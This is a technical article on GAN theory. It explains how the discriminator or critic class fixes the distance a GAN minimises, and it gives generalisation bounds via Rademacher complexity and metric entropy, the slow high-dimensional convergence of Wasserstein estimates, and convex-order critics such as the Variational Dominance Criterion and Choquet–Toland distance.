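# Discriminator Classes in GANs: Why Unrestricted Critics Generalise Poorly and What Restricting Them Achieves

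## How the discriminator class sets the distance a GAN minimises

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method for producing new samples, most often images, that resemble a given collection of data. It trains two functions, usually both neural networks. The generator turns random noise into samples, and the discriminator scores samples. Training alternates between updating the discriminator so that real data score high and generated samples score low, and updating the generator so that its samples score higher. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed the method and described it as a two-player game.

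A GAN measures how closely its samples resemble real data only through its discriminator. The discriminator class, the set of functions from which training can choose the discriminator, therefore determines which distance between real and generated data the generator minimises. It also determines how much data it takes to estimate that distance.

### From the game to a distance

Write μ for the distribution of the real data and ν for the distribution of the generator's output. In the original GAN the discriminator D returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that a sample x came from the data. Training looks for the generator that minimises, and the discriminator that maximises,

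E_μ[log D(x)] + E_ν[log(1 − D(x))],

where E_μ and E_ν are averages over the two distributions. If D may be any function at all, the maximisation splits into a separate small problem at each point x. Its solution is the density of real data at x divided by the sum of the real and generated densities. Where real samples are three times as dense as generated ones, the best D(x) is 0.75. Putting this D back into the objective leaves twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between μ and ν, minus log 4. (The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution lies from their half-and-half mixture.) It is zero only when μ and ν coincide, and at that point D equals 1/2 everywhere.

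The argument requires an unrestricted D and exact averages. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that neither is available in practice. A real discriminator is a network with a fixed number of weights, and the averages are computed from finite samples.

Both restrictions are easier to study without the logarithms. The score then need not be a probability, and the discriminator usually goes by the name of critic. For a class F of critics, the integral probability metric (IPM) between μ and ν is

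d_F(μ, ν) = sup over f in F of ( E_μ f − E_ν f ),

the largest gap in average score that any member of F can produce. Strictly speaking the original GAN falls outside this family, as *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) notes, because its ideal objective is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The difference matters less than one might expect. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, rewrote objectives of the original kind as the same gap in averages minus a penalty on f, and obtained nearly the same error bounds for them.

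Most authors assume that F contains −f whenever it contains f, which makes d_F symmetric in μ and ν. (The convex functions lack this property, so an IPM over them compares the two distributions in one direction only.) An IPM also obeys the triangle inequality, because for any third distribution λ, the gap E_μ f − E_ν f is the gap from μ to λ plus the gap from λ to ν, and each of these is at most its supremum over F. But d_F can be zero for two different distributions if no critic in F separates them.

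Familiar distances appear as F varies.

| Class F | Resulting distance | Where GANs use it |
|---|---|---|
| All functions bounded by one | Total variation | Energy-based GANs |
| All 1-Lipschitz functions (slope never above one) | Wasserstein distance | Wasserstein GAN, as defined |
| Functions both bounded by one and 1-Lipschitz | Bounded Lipschitz (Dudley) metric | Mostly in theory |
| Unit ball of a kernel space | Maximum mean discrepancy | MMD-GAN |
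| Neural networks of one fixed architecture | Neural net distance | Nearly all GANs in practice |

Different classes F can give very different distances between the same two distributions. Let μ put all its mass at 0, and let ν put half at −1 and half at +1. If F holds only straight lines with slope at most one, the distance is 0 because the two means are equal. If F holds all 1-Lipschitz functions, the distance is the Wasserstein distance, which is 1 here and is attained by f(x) = −|x|. If F holds all functions bounded by one, the distance is total variation. The critic equal to 1 at 0 and −1 elsewhere gives 2, the largest value possible. If ν's two points move in to −0.01 and +0.01, the Wasserstein distance falls to 0.01, while the other two distances stay at 0 and 2.

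The discriminator class can matter more than the loss. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) derives a GAN objective from the smallest error rate any classifier could achieve. This objective is half the total variation distance when scores are unrestricted, but the same derivation with Lipschitz scores gives an IPM much like the Wasserstein GAN's.

Researchers also understand fairly well which differences a restricted class misses. Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning*, treated the original GAN, the Wasserstein GAN and several others as one maximisation over a function class, and studied how restricting that class changes the optimum. If the discriminator can only form weighted sums of a fixed list of features, then for all the divergence-based GANs they considered, every distribution whose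 average features match those of the data is optimal, whichever divergence is used. For example, if the features are x and x², the discriminator gives a distance of zero between a coin flip between −1 and +1 and the uniform distribution from −√3 to √3, because both have mean 0 and variance 1.

### What a finite sample can establish

Someone training a GAN has access only to m observed samples from μ, and so to the empirical distribution μ̂_m, which puts weight 1/m on each sample. Training lowers the distance to μ̂_m, but the aim is a small distance to μ.

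Arora and colleagues turned this gap into a definition. Take a generated distribution ν, and let ν̂ be an empirical version of it, built from samples drawn after ν is fixed. Then ν generalises under a distance d, with a given error, if with high probability

| d(μ, ν) − d(μ̂_m, ν̂) |

is no larger than that error. The number of generated samples may grow only polynomially, since the training algorithm has to finish in polynomial time. The model here is supervised classification, where a classifier generalises when training error and test error stay close. As there, the definition does not ask for a good result: a poor generator generalises if its measured distance is correctly large. Failure means that the measured distance misleads, as it does under the Wasserstein distance when a generator merely memorises the training set.

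Zhang and colleagues preferred to use the excess error, which is closer to what a practitioner wants. Let G be the set of distributions that the available generators can produce, and let ν_m be the one that training returns. The excess error is d_F(μ, ν_m) minus the smallest d_F(μ, ν) over all ν in G, so it measures how much worse ν_m is than the best distribution in G. If training gets within ε of the lowest achievable distance to the sample, a bound on the excess error can be derived in three lines.

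1. By the triangle inequality, d_F(μ, ν_m) ≤ d_F(μ, μ̂_m) + d_F(μ̂_m, ν_m).
2. Because training came within ε of the optimum, d_F(μ̂_m, ν_m) ≤ d_F(μ̂_m, ν) + ε for every ν in G.
3. By the triangle inequality again, d_F(μ̂_m, ν) ≤ d_F(μ̂_m, μ) + d_F(μ, ν).

Chaining the lines together gives d_F(μ, ν_m) ≤ d_F(μ, ν) + 2 d_F(μ, μ̂_m) + ε. This holds for every ν in G, including the best one, so

excess error ≤ 2 d_F(μ, μ̂_m) + ε.

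The generator class does not appear on the right-hand side. A generator network ten times larger may lower the best achievable distance, but it does not change the bound on the shortfall, even if the generator can memorise the sample. A generator that reproduces the sample exactly has ν_m = μ̂_m, so its distance from μ is d_F(μ, μ̂_m). If the critics in F can barely distinguish the sample from its source, this distance is small, and memorisation does little harm as measured by d_F.

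The bound measures error in d_F itself, so a weak discriminator class can easily have a small bound. If F contains only constant functions, every distance is zero, so the guarantee holds trivially but is useless. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. When they measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a stricter criterion tied to likelihood, the bound also depends on the generator class.

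It also returns if training estimates the generated averages from a limited number of noise draws. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, include an extra term for this, which depends on the critics composed with the generators. *Statistical Error Bounds for GANs with Nonlinear Objective Functionals* (2024) derives bounds for a broad family of objectives beyond IPMs, and these also depend on both the critics alone and the critics composed with the generators. Drawing more noise shrinks the extra term and requires only more computation. Real data are scarcer, so the main question is how fast d_F(μ, μ̂_m) falls as m grows.

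### Rademacher complexity

For one fixed critic bounded by one, the average over m samples misses the true average by something like 1/√m. The supremum in d_F(μ, μ̂_m) is harder to control because it selects the worst critic after the sample is known. The standard tool for this is Rademacher complexity. Flip a fair coin for each data point X_i to get a sign σ_i of +1 or −1, and look for the critic whose scores line up best with those signs:

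R_m(F) = E [ sup over f in F of (1/m) Σ σ_i f(X_i) ].

The signs are pure noise. A class that correlates strongly with them can also correlate with the accidents of a particular sample.

An argument called symmetrisation, which Jiao and colleagues set out, links R_m(F) to d_F(μ, μ̂_m). It replaces the unknown average over μ with the average over a second, imaginary sample of the same size. The supremum then concerns differences f(X′_i) − f(X_i) between paired points from the same distribution. Swapping the two points of a pair changes no probabilities, so each difference can be given a random sign. Splitting the sum into its two halves then shows that the expected d_F(μ, μ̂_m) is at most 2 R_m(F).

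Two toy classes show the extremes. In the first, F contains all functions with values between −1 and 1. If the m data points are distinct, then for any signs the coins produce, some f in F takes exactly those values at those points, and the average in the formula is 1. This holds for every m, so the complexity does not fall and the bound does not improve as m grows.

Now let F contain 1,000 functions, each bounded by one, and let m be 10,000. Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of a finite class by √(2 log|F| / m), where |F| is the number of functions and the logarithm is natural. Here the bound is √(2 log 1000 / 10000), or about 0.037. Because the size of the class enters only through its logarithm, a million functions would raise the bound only to 0.053. Four times as much data would halve either figure.

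Zhang and colleagues' theorem converts such a number into a guarantee. (They build the factor of two into their definition of Rademacher complexity, so their values are double those given here.) If no critic exceeds Δ in absolute value, then with probability at least 1 − δ

excess error ≤ 4 R_m(F) + 2Δ √(2 log(1/δ) / m) + ε.

The middle term accounts for the chance of drawing an unusual sample. It is small because replacing one data point can change the supremum by at most 2Δ/m. Suppose the thousand functions include the negative of each member. At 95% confidence, the complexity term contributes about 0.15 and the middle term about 0.05, for a total of about 0.20 plus ε, where the largest possible distance is 2.

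### Metric entropy and Dudley's integral

Useful critic classes are infinite, but one can still count how many of their members are meaningfully different. For a resolution r, let N(r) be the smallest number of functions in F such that every member of F lies within r of one of them. The logarithm of N(r) is the metric entropy of F at resolution r.

The simplest way to use it is to pick one r, round every critic to its nearest representative, apply the finite-class bound to the N(r) representatives and add r for the rounding. Arora and colleagues argued along these lines. Dudley's integral is more economical because it uses all resolutions at once. Start with a coarse set of representatives, then correct each critic in steps, going to finer and finer sets. Fine corrections are numerous, which raises the cost of controlling them all, but they are also small, which lowers it. A step at resolution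 r costs roughly its own size times √(log N(r)) / √m. Adding up the steps gives, for a class that contains the zero function and whose members never exceed B,

R_m(F) ≤ 4s + (12/√m) × ∫ √(log N(r)) dr, with r running from s to B.

The cut-off s is free. Below it the argument stops correcting and simply accepts the remaining error.

The rate depends on how quickly the entropy grows as r shrinks. In a parametric class, such as networks of one architecture, a fixed number p of parameters determines each function. If the parameters stay in a bounded box and the function changes smoothly with them, an evenly spaced grid over the box can serve as the set of representatives. Halving r multiplies the number of grid points by 2^p, which adds only p log 2 to the entropy. This growth is slow enough that the area under the curve stays finite all the way down to zero, so the cut-off can go to zero, leaving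 a constant divided by √m. This is the parametric rate, and the dimension of the data affects at most the constant.

The constant may be very large, though. In Zhang and colleagues' version, its main part is 16√(2π) pL, where L limits how fast the critic's output changes with its parameters. With a million parameters and L equal to one, that part of the bound stays above 1 until m passes about 10¹⁵. The result therefore explains how error scales with data but gives no useful numerical guarantee for a network of ordinary size. Zhang and colleagues also give a bound that depends on the size of the weights instead of the parameter count.

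In a non-parametric class, a fixed, finite number of parameters is not enough to specify every function. The 1-Lipschitz functions are an example, because they can have new detail at every scale. For many non-parametric classes, the entropy grows like a power, r^(−k). On a d-dimensional cube, the 1-Lipschitz functions have k = d, and smoother functions have a smaller k. If k is below 2, the area under the curve is still finite and the parametric rate survives. If k is above 2, the area is infinite and the cut-off s has to stay positive. Balancing 4s against the rest of the bound puts s near m^(−1/k), and the bound guarantees no faster rate for the error. With k = 10, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as much data, compared with four times as much at the parametric rate, an effect known as the curse of dimensionality. Some non-parametric classes still reach the parametric rate, such as the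 unit ball of a kernel space with a bounded kernel.

### Large enough to detect, small enough to estimate

Enlarging F cannot lower d_F, because the supremum runs over more functions. A larger class therefore detects more differences between the distributions, but also more that come only from sampling noise. Husain, De Bortoli and Nock (2026), in *Seasoning Generative Models for a Generalization Aftertaste*, describe a trade-off in which the set of discriminators must be large enough to rule out wrong models but small enough to generalise well. They extend this to diffusion models, which generate samples by gradually removing noise and which a discriminator can correct after training. The generalisation bound for these models also depends on the Rademacher complexity of the discriminator set.

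One can put both sides of the trade-off into a single line. Suppose the distance of real interest uses some richer class H, and every function in H lies within a of some critic in F. Swapping a function in H for its nearest critic changes each of the two averages by at most a, so d_H can exceed d_F by at most 2a. Together with the excess-error bound this gives

d_H(μ, ν_m) ≤ (best d_F(μ, ν) in G) + 2 d_F(μ, μ̂_m) + ε + 2a.

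A larger F lowers a but raises d_F(μ, μ̂_m). Which effect is larger depends on the sample size and on how well F suits H, and no general rule gives the right size of F in advance.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a stronger discriminator needs more data and is also harder to optimise. The bounds above do not address this optimisation difficulty, because they take the tolerance ε as given. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best network critic is typically a non-concave maximisation, "extremely difficult to solve", and they do not study methods for it. Any critic that falls short of the supremum gives too low a value for d_F, so a small training loss can also mean that the search for a better critic failed.

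## All bounded functions and all 1-Lipschitz functions

In theory, the discriminator in the original GAN can be any function with values between 0 and 1, and the critic in the Wasserstein GAN can be any 1-Lipschitz function. Both classes can detect any difference between two distributions, because the distance each defines is zero only when the distributions are the same. But these distances are hard to estimate from data. With bounded functions, the distance between a distribution and a sample from it does not shrink as the sample grows. With 1-Lipschitz functions it shrinks, but so slowly in high dimensions that no realistic amount of data is enough for an accurate estimate.

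### The best unrestricted discriminator

When D is unrestricted, maximising the original GAN objective reduces to a separate problem at each point x. If p(x) is the density of real data there and q(x) that of generated data, the quantity to maximise is

p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)).

Setting its derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the density ratio

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The objective then equals 2 JS − log 4, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. JS is at most log 2, about 0.693, and reaches that value when the two distributions do not overlap. In that case D* is 1 wherever real data lie and 0 wherever generated data lie. Both logarithms in the objective are then zero, so the objective is zero and 2 JS equals log 4. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) extends the result to distributions without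 densities, including finite samples.

If we draw two samples of m points each from the same continuous distribution, with probability one they have no point in common. The class contains a function that equals 1 on the first sample and 0 on the second, so the measured divergence is log 2 for any m, although the true divergence is zero. Total variation fails in the same way, since its measured value is always the largest possible.

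Goodfellow and colleagues warned that optimising D to completion on a finite dataset would overfit, and in their experiments they took one discriminator step for each generator step. A perfect discriminator would also train the generator poorly. The generator learns from the slope of D at its own samples, but on finite data the objective determines D only at the 2m sample points, so those slopes could be anything.

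Adding a little noise to the samples does not help much. Arora and colleagues took two samples from one high-dimensional Gaussian and added Gaussian noise to every point. As long as the noise is smaller than a constant divided by √(log m), the divergence stays above log 2 − 1/m with high probability, because the points lie so far apart that the noise distributions around them barely overlap.

A function this discriminating can be an ordinary neural network. Princeton University's *The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter from a deep learning course, considers two samples from the same d-dimensional Gaussian, each with d³ points (a million when d = 100). A network somewhat larger than d³ can tell the two samples apart, because nearly all pairs of points are almost at right angles. The chapter adds that in real GAN training, the final discriminator can usually still distinguish the real and generated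 samples to some extent.

### Lipschitz critics and nearest neighbours

A 1-Lipschitz critic cannot jump from 1 to 0 between two nearby points. In low dimensions, this restriction solves the problem. For 1,000 uniform draws from [0, 1], the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the uniform distribution averages about 0.01, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is still log 2.

In high dimensions, however, sample points have no close neighbours. Consider the critic

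f(x) = distance from x to the nearest of the m sample points.

This function is 1-Lipschitz, because moving x changes its distance to any given point by at most the distance moved. Its average over the sample is zero, since it is zero at every sample point, and its average over the true distribution μ is the expected distance from a new draw to the nearest sample point. The Wasserstein distance between μ and the empirical distribution μ̂_m is therefore at least that large. The transport definition gives the same bound, because all of μ's mass must move to sample points, and each piece must travel at least the distance to the nearest one.

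Arora and colleagues applied this bound to the Gaussian N(0, I/d), whose d coordinates are independent with variance 1/d, so that a typical point has length close to 1. Their Lemma 1 gives, for this μ and a sample of m points,

JS(μ, μ̂_m) = log 2 and W(μ, μ̂_m) ≥ 1.1,

where W is the Wasserstein distance. The first statement holds because μ is continuous and the sample is discrete. For the second, they showed that a fresh point lies at least 1.2 from every sample point with probability at least 1 − m exp(−cd), for some constant c. If m grows only polynomially with d, this probability approaches 1. Nearly all the mass then has to travel at least 1.2, which makes the average at least 1.1. With two samples of size m from the same Gaussian, the measured distance between them is again at least 1.1, provided m² is far below exp(cd).

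For example, a 32-by-32 colour image has d = 3,072 values, and the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has m = 50,000 images.

1. The difference between two independent points has d coordinates, each with variance 2/d, so the squared distance averages 2.
2. The standard deviation of that squared distance is √(8/d), or about 0.05. Almost all pairs of points are therefore close to √2, or 1.41, apart.
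3. The smallest of 50,000 such squared distances lies a little over four standard deviations below the mean, at roughly 1.8. The nearest sample point is thus about 1.3 away.

The nearest of 50,000 points is only about five per cent closer than a typical one. Bringing the nearest point within a distance of 1.2 would take more than 10⁴⁰ samples.

### A generator that copies the training set

A generator that outputs one of the m training points at random has exactly the distribution μ̂_m, so its distance to the training data is zero. Training usually compares finite samples from both sides, which adds some error, but this error shrinks to zero as the generator produces more samples. In the example, five million samples bring the measured distance down to about 0.05. A generator that had learned μ perfectly would still be at a measured distance of at least 1.3, however many samples it produced.

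A third generator ignores its noise input and always outputs the origin, which is the mean of μ. Typical points have length close to 1, so this generator is about 1 away from both the training sample and μ.

| Generator | Distance to the 50,000 training points | Distance to μ |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the training points | 0 | At least 1.3 |
| Always outputs the origin | About 1 | About 1 |
| Samples from μ itself | At least 1.3 | 0 |

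The training loss ranks the three generators in exactly the wrong order. A generator with no variety gets a better training score than the true distribution. It is also closer to μ than the copied training set is, because the Wasserstein distance is smaller for central points than for 50,000 points scattered too thinly.

The excess-error bound is not useful here because twice the distance between μ and its sample is at least 2.6, well above the error of the generator that always outputs the origin.

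A network can act as the copying generator. The Princeton chapter gives an upper bound of order Md² on the parameters needed to output M stored images of d values each, and describes the bound as probably very loose. The 50,000 images contain about 154 million numbers. Training may or may not find such a generator. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that GANs might have some statistical advantage because the generator is updated only with gradients that pass through the discriminator, not directly with the data. But if the critic actually computed the Wasserstein distance to the sample, those gradients would still come from a loss that is minimised by copying the training set.

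### The n^(−1/d) rate

The Gaussian is one instance of a general rate. For n samples from a distribution on the unit cube in d dimensions, *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) gives the expected Wasserstein distance between the distribution and its sample as at most a constant times √d multiplied by

- n^(−1/2) for d = 1,
- √(log n / n) for d = 2,
- n^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3.

The upper bound comes from counting the critics. We can cut the cube into small cells and replace each 1-Lipschitz critic with a rounded version that is constant on every cell and whose values are multiples of a fixed step. The critic cannot change much from one cell to the next, so the value on one cell leaves at most five possible values on its neighbour. With N cells there are fewer than 5^N rounded critics, so the metric entropy is at most N log 5. Rounding to accuracy r takes at most about (4√d/r)^d cells, so the entropy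 grows like r^(−d). Dudley's integral then gives an error of order n^(−1/d) when d is at least 3, and no better rate is possible in general.

*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) sketches a geometric explanation for the lower bound. Covering a d-dimensional region takes about r^(−d) balls of radius r. Balls around n sample points can therefore cover most of the region only if their radius is at least about n^(−1/d), so a typical fresh point lies about that far from the sample. Dudley proved in 1968 that this lower bound holds for every distribution with a density, according to *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017). The paper adds that the bound still holds if any other distribution on at most n points replaces the random sample. Placing the n points more carefully can improve the constant, as the generator stuck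 at the origin shows, but not the rate.

The table shows how many samples these rates imply for an error of 0.1. All constants, including the factor √d, are set to one, so the numbers show only how the required sample size grows with dimension.

| Dimension d | Samples for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100, or about 650 with the logarithm |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ |

The true constants can change these numbers enormously, because solving for n raises them to the power d. Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, computed explicit values for distributions inside a ball of diameter 1. For d = 10, the upper bound on the expected distance is 5.73 n^(−1/10), which guarantees an error of 0.1 only once n reaches about 4 × 10¹⁷. Fournier also gives a lower bound for the uniform distribution on the ball, valid as n becomes large, with a constant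 just under 0.5. With that constant, an error of 0.1 requires at least about 6 million samples. For d = 100, the corresponding figures are roughly 10¹⁶⁵ and 10⁷⁰, and even the smaller is far too many samples to collect.

At d = 3,072, the factor n^(−1/d) in the rate barely shrinks as the sample grows. Going from one sample to 50,000 reduces it only from 1 to 0.996.

Generating more samples does not solve the problem. When both distributions are known only through samples, the bound on the error in the measured distance depends on the size of the smaller sample, and *Statistical optimal transport* notes that this bound, too, is sharp in general. Weed and Bach proved that the distance between a distribution and its sample stays very close to its expected value, so nearly every dataset of a given size gives about the same error.

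The Gaussian is an unfavourable case, though, because it varies in all d directions. Weed and Bach showed that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. Smoothness can also speed up estimation. One can also use a weaker distance. *Convergence of Empirical Measures for i.i.d. samples in W^(−α, p)* (2025) studies distances for which the exponent of n does not depend on the dimension.

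### Why Wasserstein GANs can still work

Wasserstein GANs produce good images. Arora and colleagues cite the finding of Arjovsky and colleagues, who introduced the method, that the training loss correlates well with the visual quality of the samples. This seems hard to reconcile with a lemma under which the true distribution scores worse than a copy of the training set.

The lemma does not contradict the experiments because, as Arora and colleagues point out, a Wasserstein GAN does not compute the Wasserstein distance. Its critic is a neural network with a fixed number of weights, so the GAN minimises the neural net distance, which needs far fewer samples to estimate. Zhang and colleagues also stress that the networks form a much smaller class than the 1-Lipschitz functions. The original Wasserstein GAN keeps every weight within fixed limits, which also limits the critic's slope. The distance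 it minimises can therefore never exceed a fixed multiple of the Wasserstein distance, but it can be far smaller.

Computing the nearest-neighbour critic for the 50,000 points in the example requires access to about 154 million coordinates. A network with far fewer weights cannot in general store them, so it cannot use the gap around each training point to separate the sample from the distribution it came from. For the same reason, it may fail to detect that a generator has copied the training set. The copy and the true distribution can both score close to zero under the neural net distance.

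## All convex functions

A function is convex if the line segment between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. A convex critic cannot rise and fall repeatedly, as a 1-Lipschitz critic can, and in ten dimensions the convex functions need far less data than the 1-Lipschitz functions. This advantage disappears at the dimension of even a small image, where a convex critic can also separate two samples from the same distribution. Finding the best convex critic is a convex optimisation problem, so every local optimum is global, but on a dataset of ordinary size the problem is too large to solve at every step of GAN training.

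### The convex order

Because −u is usually not convex when u is, comparing average scores over the convex functions gives an order instead of a distance. A distribution ν dominates μ in the convex order, or Choquet order, if

E_μ u ≤ E_ν u for every convex function u.

Informally, ν has the same centre as μ but is more spread out. The centres are the same because a linear function and its negative are both convex, so the inequality holds in both directions for every linear function. The squared coordinate along any direction is also convex, so ν has at least as much variance as μ in every direction.

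Strassen's theorem describes the same order without convex functions. Guéant (2026), in *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One*, gives it for any dimension: ν dominates μ exactly when one can draw a pair (X, Y), with X from μ and Y from ν, such that

X = E(Y | X).

The condition E(Y | X) = X means that Y is X plus noise that averages zero whatever the value of X. One direction of the theorem follows from Jensen's inequality. If u is convex, then u(X) = u(E(Y | X)) ≤ E(u(Y) | X), and averaging over X gives E_μ u ≤ E_ν u. The converse, that such a pair (X, Y) exists whenever this inequality holds for every convex u, is harder to prove.

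For Gaussians with mean zero, N(0, Σ_ν) dominates N(0, Σ_μ) exactly when Σ_ν − Σ_μ has no negative eigenvalue. In that case, adding independent Gaussian noise with covariance Σ_ν − Σ_μ to X gives a variable with the same distribution as Y. In the plane, a Gaussian with variances 2 and 1 along the axes dominates one with variances 1 and 1. A Gaussian with variances 4 and 0.5 has a larger total variance but does not dominate it, because it is narrower along the second axis.

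Whether a mode-collapsed generator is below the data in the convex order can depend on which mode it collapsed onto. If the data distribution is an equal mixture of three evenly spaced Gaussians of the same width, it dominates its middle component, so a generator that collapsed onto that component would be strictly below the data. If the generator collapsed onto an outer component, the means would differ and neither distribution would dominate the other.

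Most pairs of distributions cannot be ordered in this way. Two distributions with the same covariance are ordered only if they are identical, because the noise in Strassen's pair would have zero variance. Two finite samples are almost never ordered, because their means differ slightly. Training therefore requires a measure of how far a pair is from being ordered.

### The Variational Dominance Criterion and the Choquet–Toland distance

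Domingo-Enrich, Schiff and Mroueh (2022), in *Learning with Stochastic Orders*, defined such a number. Let A be the set of convex functions on a bounded region whose slope never exceeds a constant C. (They allow any compact set of gradients with the origin in its interior.) The Variational Dominance Criterion (VDC) is

VDC(ν‖μ) = sup over u in A of ( E_μ u − E_ν u ).

The VDC is the IPM formula applied to a class that is not symmetric. It is zero exactly when ν dominates μ, and it grows as ν gets further from dominating μ.

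The slope bound is essential because any positive multiple of a convex function is also convex. If some convex u has a gap E_μ u − E_ν u of 0.1, then 10u has a gap of 1 and 1000u has a gap of 100, so without a bound the supremum is infinite. If no convex function has a positive gap, the supremum is zero. The unbounded supremum would therefore show only whether the convex order holds.

Convex functions with bounded slope are enough to detect any failure of dominance. Suppose some convex function, however steep, has a positive gap. The maximum of finitely many affine functions (linear functions plus constants) can approximate it closely enough to keep the gap positive. Rounding off the corners slightly makes the slope continuous. Multiplying by a small enough positive constant then brings the slope below C, which shrinks the gap but keeps it positive.

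For example, let μ put all its mass at 0, let ν put half at −1 and half at +1, and set C = 1. Then VDC(ν‖μ) is 0, because u(0) never exceeds the average of u(−1) and u(1) for any convex u. But VDC(μ‖ν) is 1, which u(x) = |x| attains.

Adding the two directions gives what Domingo-Enrich and colleagues named the Choquet–Toland (CT) distance,

d_CT(μ, ν) = VDC(ν‖μ) + VDC(μ‖ν).

The CT distance is a true distance. If it is zero, each distribution dominates the other, so they are equal. It is also an IPM over the functions u − v, with u and v in A. Each such function has slope at most 2C, so the CT distance is at most 2C times the Wasserstein distance.

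The second half of the name comes from Toland duality, a theorem that links the VDC to optimal transport. Let W₂²(μ, λ) be the least average squared distance over which one must move mass to turn μ into λ. Then

VDC(ν‖μ) = sup over λ of ( ½W₂²(ν, λ) − ½W₂²(μ, λ) ) − ½( E_ν|x|² − E_μ|x|² ),

where λ runs over all distributions on the set of allowed gradients. The formula becomes easier to read once the squares are multiplied out. The squared lengths cancel, leaving

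VDC(ν‖μ) = sup over λ of ( T(μ, λ) − T(ν, λ) ),

where T(μ, λ) is the largest average inner product ⟨X, Z⟩ one can get by pairing draws X from μ with draws Z from λ. A widely spread distribution can align well with any λ. The VDC is the largest shortfall of ν, compared with μ, in this ability to align. At the optimum, λ is the distribution of the slopes of the best critic. In the example above, the best λ puts half its mass on slope −1 and half on slope +1, which are the two slopes of |x|.

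### Why the class is non-parametric

On the real line, every convex function is a combination of very simple ones. The hinge function (x − η)₊ is zero up to η and then rises with slope one. A convex function made of straight pieces is a linear function plus one hinge for each corner. If its slope is −1 up to x = 1, then 0 up to x = 3, and 2 from there on, it equals a constant plus

−x + (x − 1)₊ + 2(x − 3)₊.

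Limits of such sums give all other convex functions, so ν dominates μ exactly when the means agree and E(X − η)₊ ≤ E(Y − η)₊ for every η. Checking dominance therefore only requires comparing these two expectations as functions of η.

This test separates the coin flip between −1 and +1 from the uniform distribution between −√3 and √3, which a critic built from x and x² cannot tell apart. The coin flip has the higher curve at η = 0 (0.5 against 0.433) and the lower one at η = 1 (0 against 0.077), so the curves cross and neither distribution dominates. With C = 1, a convex critic can add up hinges whose slopes total at most 2, so each VDC is twice the largest gap in its direction. The VDCs are 0.134, attained by |x|, and 0.155, attained by |x − 1|, and they sum to a CT distance of 0.289.

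In two or more dimensions the natural replacement for a hinge is a function of the form (⟨ξ, x⟩ − η)₊, which is a hinge along one direction ξ. These functions are not enough. Pinelis (2025), in *Does the Convex Order Between the Distributions of Linear Functionals Imply the …*, gave a counterexample with a triangle whose corners are (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (2, 2). Let μ put a third of its mass on the midpoint of each side. Let ν put a sixth on each corner and a half on the centre, (1/3, 1/3). Along every direction, the projection of ν dominates the projection of μ, by an inequality that Tiberiu Popoviciu published in 1965. But the convex function

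u(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁, x₂)

averages 2/3 under μ and only 1/2 under ν, so ν does not dominate μ. It follows that no sum of one-directional convex functions, and no limit of such sums, equals this u, although u has only three flat pieces. Guéant built further counterexamples from distributions with full rotational symmetry, in every dimension from two upwards, so the lopsided triangle is not to blame.

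In two or more dimensions, a better choice of building blocks does not help. A building block is a convex function that is not the sum of two essentially different convex functions. On the line, the hinges are the only building blocks, up to scaling and linear terms. Haskell and Jain (2018), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, point out that in two or more dimensions the building blocks lie arbitrarily close to every function in the class, so no parametrised family comparable to the hinges generates it. They discuss increasing concave functions, the mirror image of increasing convex ones. Economists face the same difficulty when studying how a seller should design offers for buyers whose tastes are unknown. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) notes that the extreme designs are manageable with one kind of taste, but with several they are practically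 as numerous as all designs together.

Maxima of finitely many affine functions do work in every dimension. Leskelä and Vihola (2014), in *Conditional convex orders and measurable martingale couplings*, showed that such maxima, even with only rational coefficients, approximate the average of any convex function as closely as desired. A maximum of k affine functions in d dimensions has k(d + 1) parameters, so the class is parametric for a fixed k, but no fixed k is large enough.

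Even for a function as smooth as the bowl b(x) = |x|²/2, k grows quickly. The plane that touches the bowl at a point p lies below it by exactly |x − p|²/2. If we raise the plane by r, it stays within r of the bowl only up to a distance of 2√r from p. Covering the unit ball therefore takes at least (1/(2√r))^d planes. For d = 10 and r = 0.01, that is nearly ten million.

### A convex critic that memorises its sample

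Draw n points x₁, …, x_n at random from the unit sphere in d dimensions, and consider the critic

u(x) = max( 0, max over i of ⟨x_i, x⟩ − t ).

The function is convex because it is a maximum of affine functions, and it is 1-Lipschitz because each piece has slope 0 or 1. Its value at each of the n sample points is 1 − t, because the inner product of a unit vector with itself is 1.

For a new point x drawn from the same sphere, ⟨x_i, x⟩ is the cosine of the angle between two random directions, which are almost at right angles in high dimensions. The numbers below are for d = 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR-10 images, and two independent samples of 50,000 points.

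1. The cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, or 0.018.
2. A threshold of t = 0.12 is more than six and a half standard deviations above the mean. One pair of points exceeds it with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹.
3. There are 2.5 billion pairs with one point from each sample, so the expected number that exceed the threshold is about 0.03.

The critic therefore assigns 0.88 to every point of the first sample and, with a probability of about 97%, exactly zero to every point of the second. (With t = 0.13, the scores on the first sample drop to 0.87 and the probability rises to 99.9%.) In the remaining cases, one or two points of the second sample score slightly above zero, which hardly changes the average. Both samples come from the same distribution, yet with C = 1 the VDC between them is at least 0.88. The same bound holds with the samples exchanged, so the CT distance is at least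 1.76.

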